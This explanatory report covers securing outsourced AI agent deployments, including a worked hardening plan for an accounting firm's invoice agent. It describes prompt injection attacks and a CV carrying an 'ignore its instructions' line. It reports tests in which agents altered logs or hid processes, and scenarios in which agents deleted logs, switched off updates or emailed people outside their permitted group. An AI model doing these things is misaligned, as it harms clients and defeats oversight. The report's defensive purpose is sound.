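# Outside providers of secure deployment for AI agents: services, certification and liability

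## AI agents and the parties to an outsourced deployment

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human direction. A chatbot asked about an overdue invoice writes a reply, while an agent can look up the account, draft and send a reminder, and record it in the ledger. Organisations use agents to answer customers, process documents and write software, but many have nobody on staff who knows how to set one up safely. They pay an outside firm or person to install and configure the agent, hand it over to staff and sometimes keep running it. That firm or person is the deployment provider, and the organisation that uses the agent in its own work is the client.

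Clients who hire a provider because they lack expertise also lack the expertise to judge its work. Buyers of electrical wiring and payment systems have long had the same problem, and inspections, certificates and insurance developed in response. Similar arrangements for AI agents are only now starting to appear.

### What an agent consists of

An AI agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes three steps: the model plans how to make progress on a task, the system acts through its tools, and the outcome returns to the model as input for the next plan. The software that runs this loop, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. It can also pause the loop until a person approves a step.

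Agents differ in the parts built around the loop. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists among these parts the model, its standing instructions, its memory of earlier work, its tools, the controls that limit what it does and the logs that record it. An agent also needs credentials, which are the keys, tokens and accounts that other systems use to recognise it. For example, an agent can't use a payment tool without a login to the bank, and a thief who copies that login can do whatever the agent could do with it.

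Someone must choose the agent's configuration for each deployment, which consists of the model version, instructions, tools, credentials, permissions, network access, the actions that need approval, and what the logs record. In IMDA's example of a software engineering agent, the most restricted configuration lets the agent see a list of files but requires approval to open one, and doesn't let it write to files or access the web. The least restricted configuration, which could use the same model, lets the agent browse the web, write code, run tests and release the result on its own.

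### One model, different outcomes

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much an agent's set-up affects its security. It tested the same models under three harnesses, using 128 test cases in a sealed environment. Each case paired an ordinary task with a hostile instruction hidden in a file, message or web page that the agent would handle. With the model GLM-5.2, the attack succeeded in 54.7% of runs under the OpenClaw harness, 23.8% under Hermes and 12.6% under Nanobot. The agent finished its ordinary task in more than 90% of runs under all three, so a client who checked only whether the work got done would have seen almost no sign of the attacks.

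The experiment does not show which feature of each harness made the difference. Another language model scored the results and agreed with fixed checks on about 90% of a sample, so any single figure could be wrong, but scoring error is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. Averaged over the four models that ran on all three harnesses, attacks succeeded most often when the agent was doing configuration work central to deployment, such as setting up connectors, credentials or policies.

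The second experiment changed the wording of the instructions and left everything else alone. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, a compliance consultant for two days a month and no security team. An agent had to email quarterly performance updates while a manager sent six messages pressing for a larger number of recipients. One version of the instructions spelled out who could receive the email: existing clients, classed as professional investors, who had consented to marketing. The other stated only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". With the full instructions the agent wrote to people outside the permitted group in 4 of 15 runs. With the vague ones it did so in 13 of 15, and in the worst run it reached 220 people when 14 were eligible. (Voroshilov's abstract gives two breaches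 for the full instructions, but that figure belongs to runs with three messages from the manager; four is the like-for-like number.)

The firm was fictional, the records were synthetic, and Voroshilov, who sells advice on AI governance, scored the runs alone. The result is good evidence that a missing sentence can produce this failure, but it doesn't show how often real firms suffer it. Still, the two experiments agree, and Voroshilov seems right to infer from them that assurance about a model does not carry over to a deployment of that model.

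### Prompt injection and least privilege

The hostile instructions in the HarnessRisk cases are examples of prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in material an agent reads and the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a simpler case. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

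The trick can work because a language model receives its instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what should come next. Nothing inside the model marks one part as a command and the other as data. Database engineers reliably prevent a similar attack, SQL injection, by making the database handle commands and data separately. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent remedy, and that designers should assume some attacks will succeed. The damage then depends on what the agent can reach, because a successful attacker can in effect use its tools.

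That is the main argument for least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. In IMDA's example, a coding assistant that already has an up-to-date copy of the relevant manuals may not need general web search. Removing the search would have little effect on the assistant's work and would close one route by which a stranger's text could enter.

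### Who knows what, and who controls what

Eight kinds of party take part in an outsourced deployment or have a stake in it. The table lists them roughly in the order they become involved.

| Party | What it controls | What it is placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and which model versions stay available | How the model behaved in the developer's own tests |
| Agent vendor | The harness, the default settings and the tools on offer | How the product works and where it has failed |
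| Deployment provider | The configuration, and often administrator access while the work lasts | How similar set-ups have gone for other clients |
| Client | The purpose of the agent, the data, and whether it keeps running | Its own legal duties, records and staff |
| Auditor or certifier | Whether to issue or withdraw a certificate | What it tests, and the evidence it receives |
| Accreditation body | Whether to recognise the certifier | The certifier's methods, competence and independence |
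| Insurer | Price, conditions and exclusions | What the applicant discloses, and past claims |
| People affected by the agent | Almost nothing | The effect on themselves, often after the event |

The marketing consent rule in Voroshilov's simulation shows why it matters that different parties know different things. Nobody at the model developer or the agent vendor could have known the rule. In a firm of that kind, a compliance officer typically knows it but hasn't written it down, and may not realize that an agent needs it in writing. A deployment provider is best placed to get the rule written down, but only if it asks. A provider that installs the same template for every client will miss it.

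Providers may also lack information about the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The researchers found no public information for 135 of 240 entries about safety, and only four of the products had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it. A vendor may have run tests that it does not publish, and a provider with a contract can ask for the results. Without them, the provider has to find the product's weak points itself.

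The client bears the most responsibility relative to what it can observe. IMDA says that organisations remain accountable for what the agents they deploy do, but acknowledges that an outside supplier's agent is hard to observe and control. It advises these organisations to set out each side's obligations in a contract and to ask for technical features such as logs of the agent's actions. If the supplier cannot provide these features, IMDA suggests choosing another solution or giving the agent a narrower task.

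People affected by an agent may not know that one is involved. Most of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined do not disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI. In the worst of Voroshilov's runs, the people affected would have been the roughly two hundred who were sent financial mail without a lawful basis.

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains models and sells agents, and in May 2026 it announced a majority-owned company that installs them for customers (OpenAI, 2026). Combining roles can help reports of faults reach the people able to repair them more directly, but it also leaves fewer outsiders with a reason to look for faults. Even together, the eight parties do not always control the whole situation. Reid and colleagues point out that when a client's agent deals with other organisations' agents, the interaction can cause failures that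 no single organisation's controls can address.

### Configuring, checking and vouching

Buyers easily confuse three services: configuring an agent, checking its configuration, and vouching for whoever configured it. Configuration changes the agent, while a check produces findings without changing it, and those findings apply to the version and settings examined. Vouching concerns a person or firm. A credential doesn't guarantee good work on a particular job, and an installer can do careful work without one.

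The value of a check also depends on what the checker looks at. Every email in Voroshilov's simulation was well written and had correct figures, so a reviewer of outgoing mail would have found nothing to object to. The breach was in the agent's choice of recipients, and finding it would have required comparing a record of the agent's searches with the list of people it had permission to contact.

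Certification can apply to an agent or to the people who install it. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines it as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons", as quoted in *What is certification?* (2021) by IAF, which was the international forum for accreditation bodies until it closed on 1 January 2026. This means that someone other than the seller or the buyer states in writing that a thing or a person meets a published standard. For individuals, certification is easily confused with a certificate for completing a course. ANSI, the American standards institute, distinguishes the two in *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*, explaining that certification requires an assessment of the person's competence.

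Accreditation is a formal finding, usually by a national body, that a certifier is competent and impartial. In *Accreditation vs Certification*, UKAS, the British national body, calls certifiers "the checkers" and says it exists to "check the checkers". The finding covers only named activities. A laboratory accredited to test saliva for one virus is not accredited to test blood as a result, and accreditation to audit information security does not show that a certifier can audit an AI agent. A buyer therefore has to ask whether the certifier is accredited and for what. The buyer should also ask who owns the scheme, meaning who writes its rules and decides who may audit under them. The owner can be a private company, as with AIUC-1, a standard for agents that appeared in 2025.

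### What the cyber agencies advise

Governments have given fairly blunt advice on how far to trust AI agents. On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance (announced by the US agency CISA, 2026). The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), sorts the risks into five groups and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

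- **Privilege.** A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits that access, alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent did it all.
- **Design and configuration.** A customer support agent includes an outside scheduling component that nobody has vetted, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component moves on to billing and refunds.
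- **Behavioural.** An agent meets its goal in a way nobody wanted. Told to keep a system running, it might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structural.** Agents and tools depend on one another so closely that a small flaw in one spreads false information or overload through the rest.
- **Accountability.** Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and the scattered logs do not reveal which of them, or whose design decision, caused it.

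The groups overlap, despite their separate headings. In the agencies' main behavioural scenario, a user outside the IT department asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. It can do this only because someone gave it write access to the whole file system, which is a privilege mistake. A deployment provider cannot retrain the model, but it can often limit the damage from bad behaviour by restricting the agent's access.

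The agencies say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They advise organisations to begin small and to consider whether a simpler solution, or dropping the task altogether, would serve as well. They are cautious because the field is immature. Until standards and evaluation methods improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), an edition revised in September, keeps the low-risk limit.

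Providers are selling deployment for more than low-risk tasks. Ten days after the guidance came out, OpenAI launched its deployment company to build systems for customers' "most important work", with engineers who would connect its models to customers' data and core business processes. In July, Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) described the purpose as AI for "core business operations". The agencies open their guidance by observing that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. They also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which would have little use if everyone kept to low-risk tasks.

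Judging individual actions rather than whole departments removes some of the conflict. Dayos, a business software company whose case IMDA presents, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, by whether a mistake was reversible, and by whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a repair and an engineer approves it. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. IT support is important to a company, but most of the actions within it are minor. Sensitive data is harder to divide up, because an agent that answers customers needs their records even for a trivial question. A client who buys such an agent for core work will therefore usually be going beyond the agencies' advice on sensitive data, however carefully the provider limits what the agent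 can do.

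## How a provider configures an agent securely

A hypothetical accounting firm with 40 staff and no security team receives about 200 supplier invoices a month by email, mostly for a few hundred pounds each. Its finance manager has installed an agent that reads the invoices, enters them in the ledger and prepares the payments. The agent does this well, but the manager connected it through their own login because that was quickest. It can therefore open every mailbox the manager can, edit any entry in the ledger and release up to £50,000 a day from the firm's bank account. A partner notices and hires a deployment provider.

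The cyber agencies would probably advise against the project, because payments and bank details are risky and sensitive to handle. A firm that goes ahead anyway needs a configuration that keeps mistakes small and easy to reverse. The work has eleven steps, which rarely run in strict order because the provider usually has to go back and change a permission or a tool after a failed test.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
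|---|---|---|
| Choose the task | Staff explanations of how invoices get paid | A written statement of what the agent may and may not do |
| List data and systems | Accounts, shared folders and their owners | A map of everything within the agent's reach |
| Set up an identity | The map and the firm's staff directory | A separate account with narrow, expiring credentials |
| Isolate the agent | The few network connections it needs | A closed environment with no public entrance |
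| Approve tools | The vendor's list of connectors | A short list with fixed versions |
| Separate instructions from content | Every source of text the agent reads | Protected instructions, and a fixed form for invoice data |
| Set approvals | The cost of each possible mistake | Limits that the ledger and bank enforce |
| Log | The questions an investigator would ask | A record the agent cannot alter |
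| Test | Ordinary, awkward and hostile invoices | A list of failures, each repaired or accepted |
| Hand over | Settings, test results and open risks | A named owner who can switch the agent off |
| Control changes | Updates, security notices and staff requests | A dated record of changes and repeated tests |

### Choosing the task and tracing the data

At the first meeting, the provider asks the staff who handle invoices to go through a recent batch and explain each decision. Some of their rules are unwritten. For example, the accounts clerk never pays into a supplier's new bank account until someone has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. This step addresses the failure in Voroshilov's simulation, where the vague instructions left out the rule on recipients.

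The provider then sorts the agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend. A clerk can correct a wrong ledger entry in a minute, but money sent to a stranger may never be recovered. So the agent may enter invoices and draft payments, but it may not release payments, change bank details, run payroll or open client tax files. If nearly all the invoices came from a few suppliers in a standard electronic format, an ordinary import program would do the job without a model that an attacker could manipulate, and the provider ought to say so even if it loses a fee.

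Next the provider lists the data and systems the agent can reach, including those it has no reason to use. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) reconstructs what can happen when nobody does this, based on a Reddit user's report about OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with dummy passwords in place of real ones. A user asks the assistant to debug a project on the user's own computer. The assistant looks through nearby configuration files, reads the passwords and keys stored there, and may repeat them in its answer. At the accounting firm, the provider finds a spreadsheet of passwords for client tax portals on the shared drive. The provider gives the agent a folder that contains only invoices, and tells the firm to move the passwords somewhere safer.

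Akhond and colleagues also matched problems reported in 162 Reddit posts and 180 entries from OpenClaw's public issue tracker against a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. They counted 521 weaknesses of 59 types, concentrated in access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution. They did not confirm that an attacker could exploit each one, so the counts show which problems people encounter and write about, not how often installations fail.

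### Identity and credentials

The provider gives the agent its own account, so the firm can tell the agent's actions from the finance manager's and can shut the agent out without locking out the manager. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register of approved agents, and they want systems to refuse any agent or key that is not in the register.

The agent's credentials should also be narrow and expire quickly. The accounting firm's agent runs four times a day, and at the start of each run a separate service issues it two tokens. One can read a single mailbox and expires after 15 minutes, and the other can create draft entries in the ledger. The mailbox and the ledger check the tokens at every request. If they checked only at start-up, an attacker could keep using permission that the firm had since withdrawn.

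*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw that shows why access tokens should expire quickly. OpenClaw could accept a connection address from a web link and send the user's access token there without asking. Although the flaw was in the product, the configuration determines how much a thief can do with a stolen token. The finance manager's permanent login would let a thief come back for months, but a token that opens one mailbox and expires after fifteen minutes would limit the thief to that mailbox for that time.

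Stored data needs the same care. According to Claw Times, which retold a VentureBeat interview, a criminal offered in early 2026 to sell access to a chief executive's computer, where the executive's OpenClaw assistant kept everything in unencrypted text files. Those files would have made the computer much more useful to a buyer, though the break-in may have been unrelated to the agent's configuration.

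Not every bank or ledger product offers roles this narrow. If the firm's bank allows only full access or none, the agent should stop at the ledger and leave a person to enter the payments.

### Isolation, and the scans for OpenClaw

An agent should run in an environment that holds nothing else of value and accepts no connections from the public internet. At the accounting firm, the provider moves the agent from the finance manager's laptop to a separate virtual machine. That machine can contact only the mailbox, the ledger, the bank and the model developer's service, and staff reach its control page through the firm's private network.

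OpenClaw installations have often lacked this protection. The software was designed to run on a user's own computer and connect to email, calendars and other services, and some users pay an installer to set it up. In *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys, a company that scans the internet, describes searching for public pages with the title of OpenClaw's control panel. It found 21,639 installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. Most still required an access token, so a stranger could find them but not get in without one.

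Later counts of exposed OpenClaw installations varied widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, with 63% of them vulnerable. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, put the total above 135,000 on 12 February. Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March, according to the blog longform.social. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying AI agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March, with over 15,000 open to direct takeover through known flaws.

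These figures do not form a trend because, as longform.social points out, the scanners measured different things at different times, and an operator could drop out of the headline count by closing a single port. A cautious reading is that tens of thousands of installations were reachable in early 2026, which does not mean they were broken into. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breach activity, but this does not show that attackers got in through the agent, since a carelessly run machine may have several weaknesses.

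Accounts of the cause also differ. Censys says that OpenClaw listens only on the local machine by default, and that its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote use. *ASTELD* attributes the problem to mistakes in container settings, cloud hosting and users' deliberate choices. SecurityScorecard, as Constantinescu reports it, blames "convenience-first defaults". Whatever the cause, a provider can try to open the control page from an outside connection after installation. This takes a few minutes and shows whether that particular installation is exposed, which the documentation cannot show.

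One Reddit report in Akhond and colleagues' collection describes an installation with a control interface open to outsiders, isolation switched off, passwords in plain text and insufficient logging. An outsider who found the interface would have met few further barriers, and the owner might never have known. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* concludes that the immediate risk comes from access and exposed infrastructure, not from autonomy. SecurityScorecard sells services that address this risk, but the other scans support its view.

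### Tools and connectors

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. A tool server is a program that offers an agent a set of actions, such as searching a ledger or sending an email, with a plain-language description of each that the model reads when it chooses an action. Strangers on the internet cannot reach a tool server that runs on the same machine as the agent, but a tool server on the internet needs access control, which MCP does not enforce.

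Several scans have looked for tool servers that strangers can reach. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* (2025) identified 1,862, and all 119 that were checked by hand listed their tools to anyone who asked. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 on 28 April 2026. Their tool names suggest that 145 handled email and similar messages, 36 handled billing and invoicing, and 9 processed payments. The total passed 21,000 on 6 May, but Censys had begun scanning only on 24 April, so part of the rise probably reflects a more complete search. Censys read the advertised lists without running any tool, and it suspected that at least one alarming server was a decoy.

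For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contacted 28,715 candidate addresses and confirmed 7,973 working servers, of which 3,233 (40.55%) required no authentication. They examined a random sample of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them.

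One exception, the clearest incident of misconfiguration in this field, involved a company that had connected a tool server to its customer records for internal use but had not set up authentication. Anyone who connected could use the tool's normal functions to query more than 5,000 records, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the problem, and it received an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities for 2025.

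For *Exposed by Design* (2026), the independent researcher Padilla confirmed 640 servers in July 2026, tested how 414 of them behaved and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Of the servers tested, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without handing over a password. That figure may overstate the risk, because a server without OAuth can still require a key, as 29% did in Zhou and colleagues' survey. Servers with OAuth can also be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each.

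Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers in one scan had disappeared three days later, and takes this as a sign of hasty deployment without security review. Many may have been experiments. Either way, if a client uses a connector that an unknown developer built quickly, there may be nobody to repair it.

The provider therefore approves connectors one at a time. It checks who publishes each connector, locks its version, confirms that it rejects unauthorized users and prevents the agent from adding others. The agencies also ask for tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The accounting firm's agent came with eleven connectors, including web search and a calendar. It keeps four: the invoice mailbox, a document reader, the ledger and the bank's facility for draft payments.

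### Keeping instructions apart from invoices

The agent's instructions come from the firm, but an invoice and the email that carries it come from outside. A language model receives all of this as text, so the provider has to separate the instructions from the outside content in the software around the model.

At the accounting firm, the provider splits the work between two components. The first reads the email and the invoice but has no tools. It fills in a fixed form with the supplier's number, the invoice number, the date and the amount. The second can write to the ledger but receives only the completed form. If an invoice contains a hidden sentence telling the agent to pay someone else, the form can't pass that sentence on, because the software accepts only a number in the amount field. The agencies similarly recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what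 passes between them.

The form reduces the risk from a hostile invoice but does not remove it. The invoice can still cause the first component to enter a wrong amount, and a free-text "notes" field would let whole sentences through again. The provider therefore takes bank details only from the firm's own supplier list. This guards against the kind of hidden instruction that Bai and colleagues tested.

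### Approvals and payment limits

The agencies say that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. They also want any request to delete logs held until someone has reviewed it.

The accounting firm's permissions change as follows.

| Access | As first installed | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The finance manager's login | The agent's own account, with a named owner |
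| Credentials | Permanent password in a settings file | Tokens that expire after 15 minutes |
| Email | Read, send and delete in every mailbox the manager can open | Read one invoice mailbox |
| Files | The whole shared drive | One folder of invoices |
| Ledger | Edit any entry and any supplier's bank details | Create draft invoice entries and read the supplier list |
| Drafting payments | Any recipient, up to £50,000 a day | Existing suppliers only, up to £2,000 each and £10,000 a day |
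| Releasing payments | The agent releases them itself | One partner releases a batch, or two if it exceeds £5,000 |
| Network | The open internet | Mailbox, ledger, bank and model service |
| Tools | Eleven connectors that update themselves | Four connectors at fixed versions |
| Logs | On the agent's machine, where it can edit them | In a separate store that it cannot change |

When an invoice exceeds £2,000, the agent enters it in the ledger and a member of staff prepares the payment. About ten invoices arrive on a normal working day, so the agent should rarely reach the daily limit.

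Before hardening, an attacker who controlled the agent for a day could have sent £50,000 to any account. After hardening, the attacker would need a partner's approval to send anything. If the partners approved all the agent's draft payments without checking them, the firm could lose at most £10,000 a day, and the money would go to existing suppliers, who might return it. The purchasing agent in the agencies' hypothetical example had no comparable barrier.

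This setup works only if the ledger and the bank enforce the limits. If a ban on payments above £2,000 appears only in the agent's instructions, hostile text in an invoice may override it, because the model receives both as text. Partners who have released hundreds of correct drafts will also tend to stop reading them, so the approval page should show the original invoice beside the draft and highlight anything unusual, such as an amount three times the supplier's average.

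### Logging and testing

A useful log lets an investigator trace a payment from the email through the completed form, the ledger entry and the draft to the person who released it. It should also record changes to permissions. The agencies warn that complete logs of an agent's reasoning are large, repetitive and hard to search. The accounting firm's provider keeps those logs for 30 days and a shorter record of actions for as long as the firm keeps its accounts.

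The agent must not be able to alter either record. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) includes 28 attempts to make QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw, evade defences, for example by altering logs or hiding processes. About 36% of them succeeded. If the log is kept in a separate store, an attacker who controls the agent can still add misleading actions to it but cannot remove earlier ones.

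The provider tests the agent in a copy of the firm's systems with no real money. It starts with ordinary invoices, then tries awkward ones, such as duplicates, credit notes and bills in foreign currencies, and then invoices with hidden instructions or altered bank details. It also disconnects the ledger halfway through a run to check that the agent stops and calls for a person instead of guessing. Bai and colleagues' agents did their ordinary work well even where most attacks succeeded, so the firm would learn very little about security from testing that work alone.

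The provider should run each test many times, because an agent may act differently on identical input. If a hostile invoice fails to deceive the agent in all 30 runs, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and even those cover only that invoice and very similar ones. A certifier may later run its own tests, but the provider should test the agent seriously first.

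After the tests, the agent starts work in stages. For two weeks it fills in forms while the clerk enters the same invoices by hand, and their entries are compared at the end of each day. The agent then starts creating ledger entries, and a month later it starts drafting payments. If errors rise at any stage, the firm returns the agent to the previous stage.

### Handover and later changes

The provider hands over the map of systems, the permission table, the test results and a list of remaining risks. The finance manager becomes the agent's named owner and practises switching it off, and the staff then process a day's invoices by hand. The provider also closes or narrows its own administrator access. Shortcuts that help during installation can easily remain in place afterwards. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* cites an assessment by OWASP, a software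 security organisation, that agents often start work with exposed management ports and excessive privileges.

The configuration starts going out of date immediately. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories against the product between 31 January and 15 April 2026, or about six a day. Researchers filed 150 of them in the second half of February, while the developers were still merging fixes for the previous batch. The number is high partly because many people are looking for flaws. But a 40-person firm cannot read six advisories a day and work out which ones matter to it, so the handover agreement has to name someone to do this.

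Delaying a security fix leaves a known vulnerability open, but an automatic update can change the agent's behaviour without anyone testing it. The accounting firm's provider tests each security fix on 40 test invoices and installs it within three days if the tests pass. It runs the full set of tests for a new model version, a new tool or a wider permission.

Small requests deserve particular suspicion. Six months after handover, a partner might ask for the agent to answer suppliers' questions about late payments. The agent would then need permission to send email, and an agent that reads strangers' messages, holds financial records and can send email could leak those records. The provider should therefore take the request back to the first step. In the agencies' purchasing scenario, the organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only at first deployment, and other agents later came to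 rely on that agent.

OpenClaw's users recommend much the same controls. Akhond and colleagues identified seven strategies in 543 suggestions from Reddit comments: least privilege, isolation, monitoring, review of outside components, careful handling of credentials, human approval and network restrictions. The agreement is encouraging, although some of those users were probably repeating published advice. Neither the Reddit suggestions nor the agencies' guidance measures how much each control reduces losses, so a provider that has time for only some of them must use its own judgement to choose. Removing the agent's power to release payments would be a sensible first step, because it protects the firm even when several other controls fail.

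### What configuration cannot fix

Prompt injection remains possible after all eleven steps. Even under the most resistant harness that Bai and colleagues tried with GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded in 12.6% of runs. If each hostile invoice sent to the accounting firm independently had that chance of working, an attacker who sent ten would have about a 74% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 0.126)<sup>10</sup>). The firm's true rate could be far lower or higher, since the firm uses a different model and different controls. Even a low rate matters, though, because an attacker can try many times at almost no cost.

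The figure was higher in the tests of QClaw, where 113 of 205 attacks (55%) succeeded, including 12 of 14 attempts to obtain credentials. The test's categories describe the attacker's goal, not how the instruction reached the agent, so 55% is not a success rate for prompt injection. It suggests how much an agent may do for an attacker once an instruction gets through.

Better models should help. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider can reasonably prefer such a model, but it still has to test the model with the client's own tools and plan for attacks that succeed. At the accounting firm, a successful prompt injection could produce a false ledger entry or a draft payment to the wrong supplier, but a person can catch and reverse either one.

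Some frauds involve no injection. A criminal who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox can send a well-made invoice for work that nobody did. The agent would read and enter it correctly, and a hurried clerk might do the same. Only checking the invoice against the firm's orders, or phoning the supplier, would expose the fraud.

An agent can also break a rule when no one is attacking it. Voroshilov's agent sometimes did so even with the full instructions. To prevent that, the firm in the simulation would have needed a mail system that refused the other addresses.

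### Cheaper attackers

Automated searching makes it less safe for small firms to assume that attackers will overlook them. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks, examined 14 days of logs from a small web host with a handful of low-traffic sites. Someone had been systematically probing the host for tool servers, AI configuration files and locally run models, though it had none of them.

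Attackers also use agents. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a criminal operation that scanned millions of targets for a known flaw in web software and broke into more than 900. The operators used OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to support the break-ins and organise the work, then sorted the victims to see which were worth more attention. Investigators learned of this because the criminals had left their own server exposed.

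An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives some idea of what the strongest models can do against better defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login to the company's systems, and had to obtain the credentials of the research division's administrator. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that its median run took longer than the five hours in that headline, at 15.4 hours,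 and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which would normally restrict this kind of work. The network's computers had automated protection, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.

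Some of these caveats are little reassurance to a small accounting firm, which also has nobody watching for alarms at night and may well be behind on updates. It does use cloud services, which is a real difference, so the success rate does not carry over. Still, if an attempt costs a few hundred dollars in computing and needs no skilled person, a firm that pays suppliers £10,000 a day becomes a reasonable target.

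A mistake in the network router's settings also let the models pass off their connections as internal ones and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had built the network with help from a specialist security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design. A provider working alone for a 40-person firm should expect to make similar mistakes, and its price should include the cost of having someone else look for them.

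## Who sells deployment services and how buyers choose

An organisation that wants an agent installed can hire a company owned by a model developer, a large consultancy, a managed service provider that already looks after its computers, or a freelancer. Prices vary widely. One client of Anthropic's deployment venture paid a few million dollars for a project, while a freelancer in Beijing charged about 500 yuan (roughly $70) in March 2026 to install OpenClaw in person. The cheapest sellers tend to serve the buyers least able to judge their work.

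### Providers that model developers own

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company on 11 May 2026 with more than $4 billion of initial investment. OpenAI keeps majority ownership and control, and 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators are partners. At the launch, OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm, to give the new company about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. The company's engineers work inside the client's organisation. They first study where AI would be most valuable, then choose a few workflows with the client's managers, and build, test and deploy systems for those workflows.

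In July the company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. Axios notes that Palantir has long placed its own engineers with customers. Later that month the Deployment Company was still choosing its first clients and planned to favour organisations that had long worked with OpenAI, according to Zhao (赵), in *全力推动企业部署AI*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. By mid-August it had about 200 people, and a separate team inside OpenAI had about 140, according to Ojstersek (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s Forward Deployed Engineer Role*, which draws on an interview with that team's head. Even if all 200 were engineers working alone, they could serve only 200 clients at a time, while more than a million businesses use OpenAI's products.

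Anthropic's equivalent is Ode, a $1.5 billion venture with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. It is meant for mid-sized organisations, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build and run AI systems themselves (Anthropic, *Building a new enterprise AI services company*, 2026). The venture bought the services firm Fractional AI in May, and Fractional AI's founders now run Ode with a team that includes engineers from Anthropic (Hellman & Friedman, 2026). Ode had roughly 160 senior engineers in August, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in *AI: Frontier Labs’ FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (Parekh, 2026). The same month, it bought Casper Studios, which specialises in connecting Claude to clients' existing systems (Millward, *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*, 2026).

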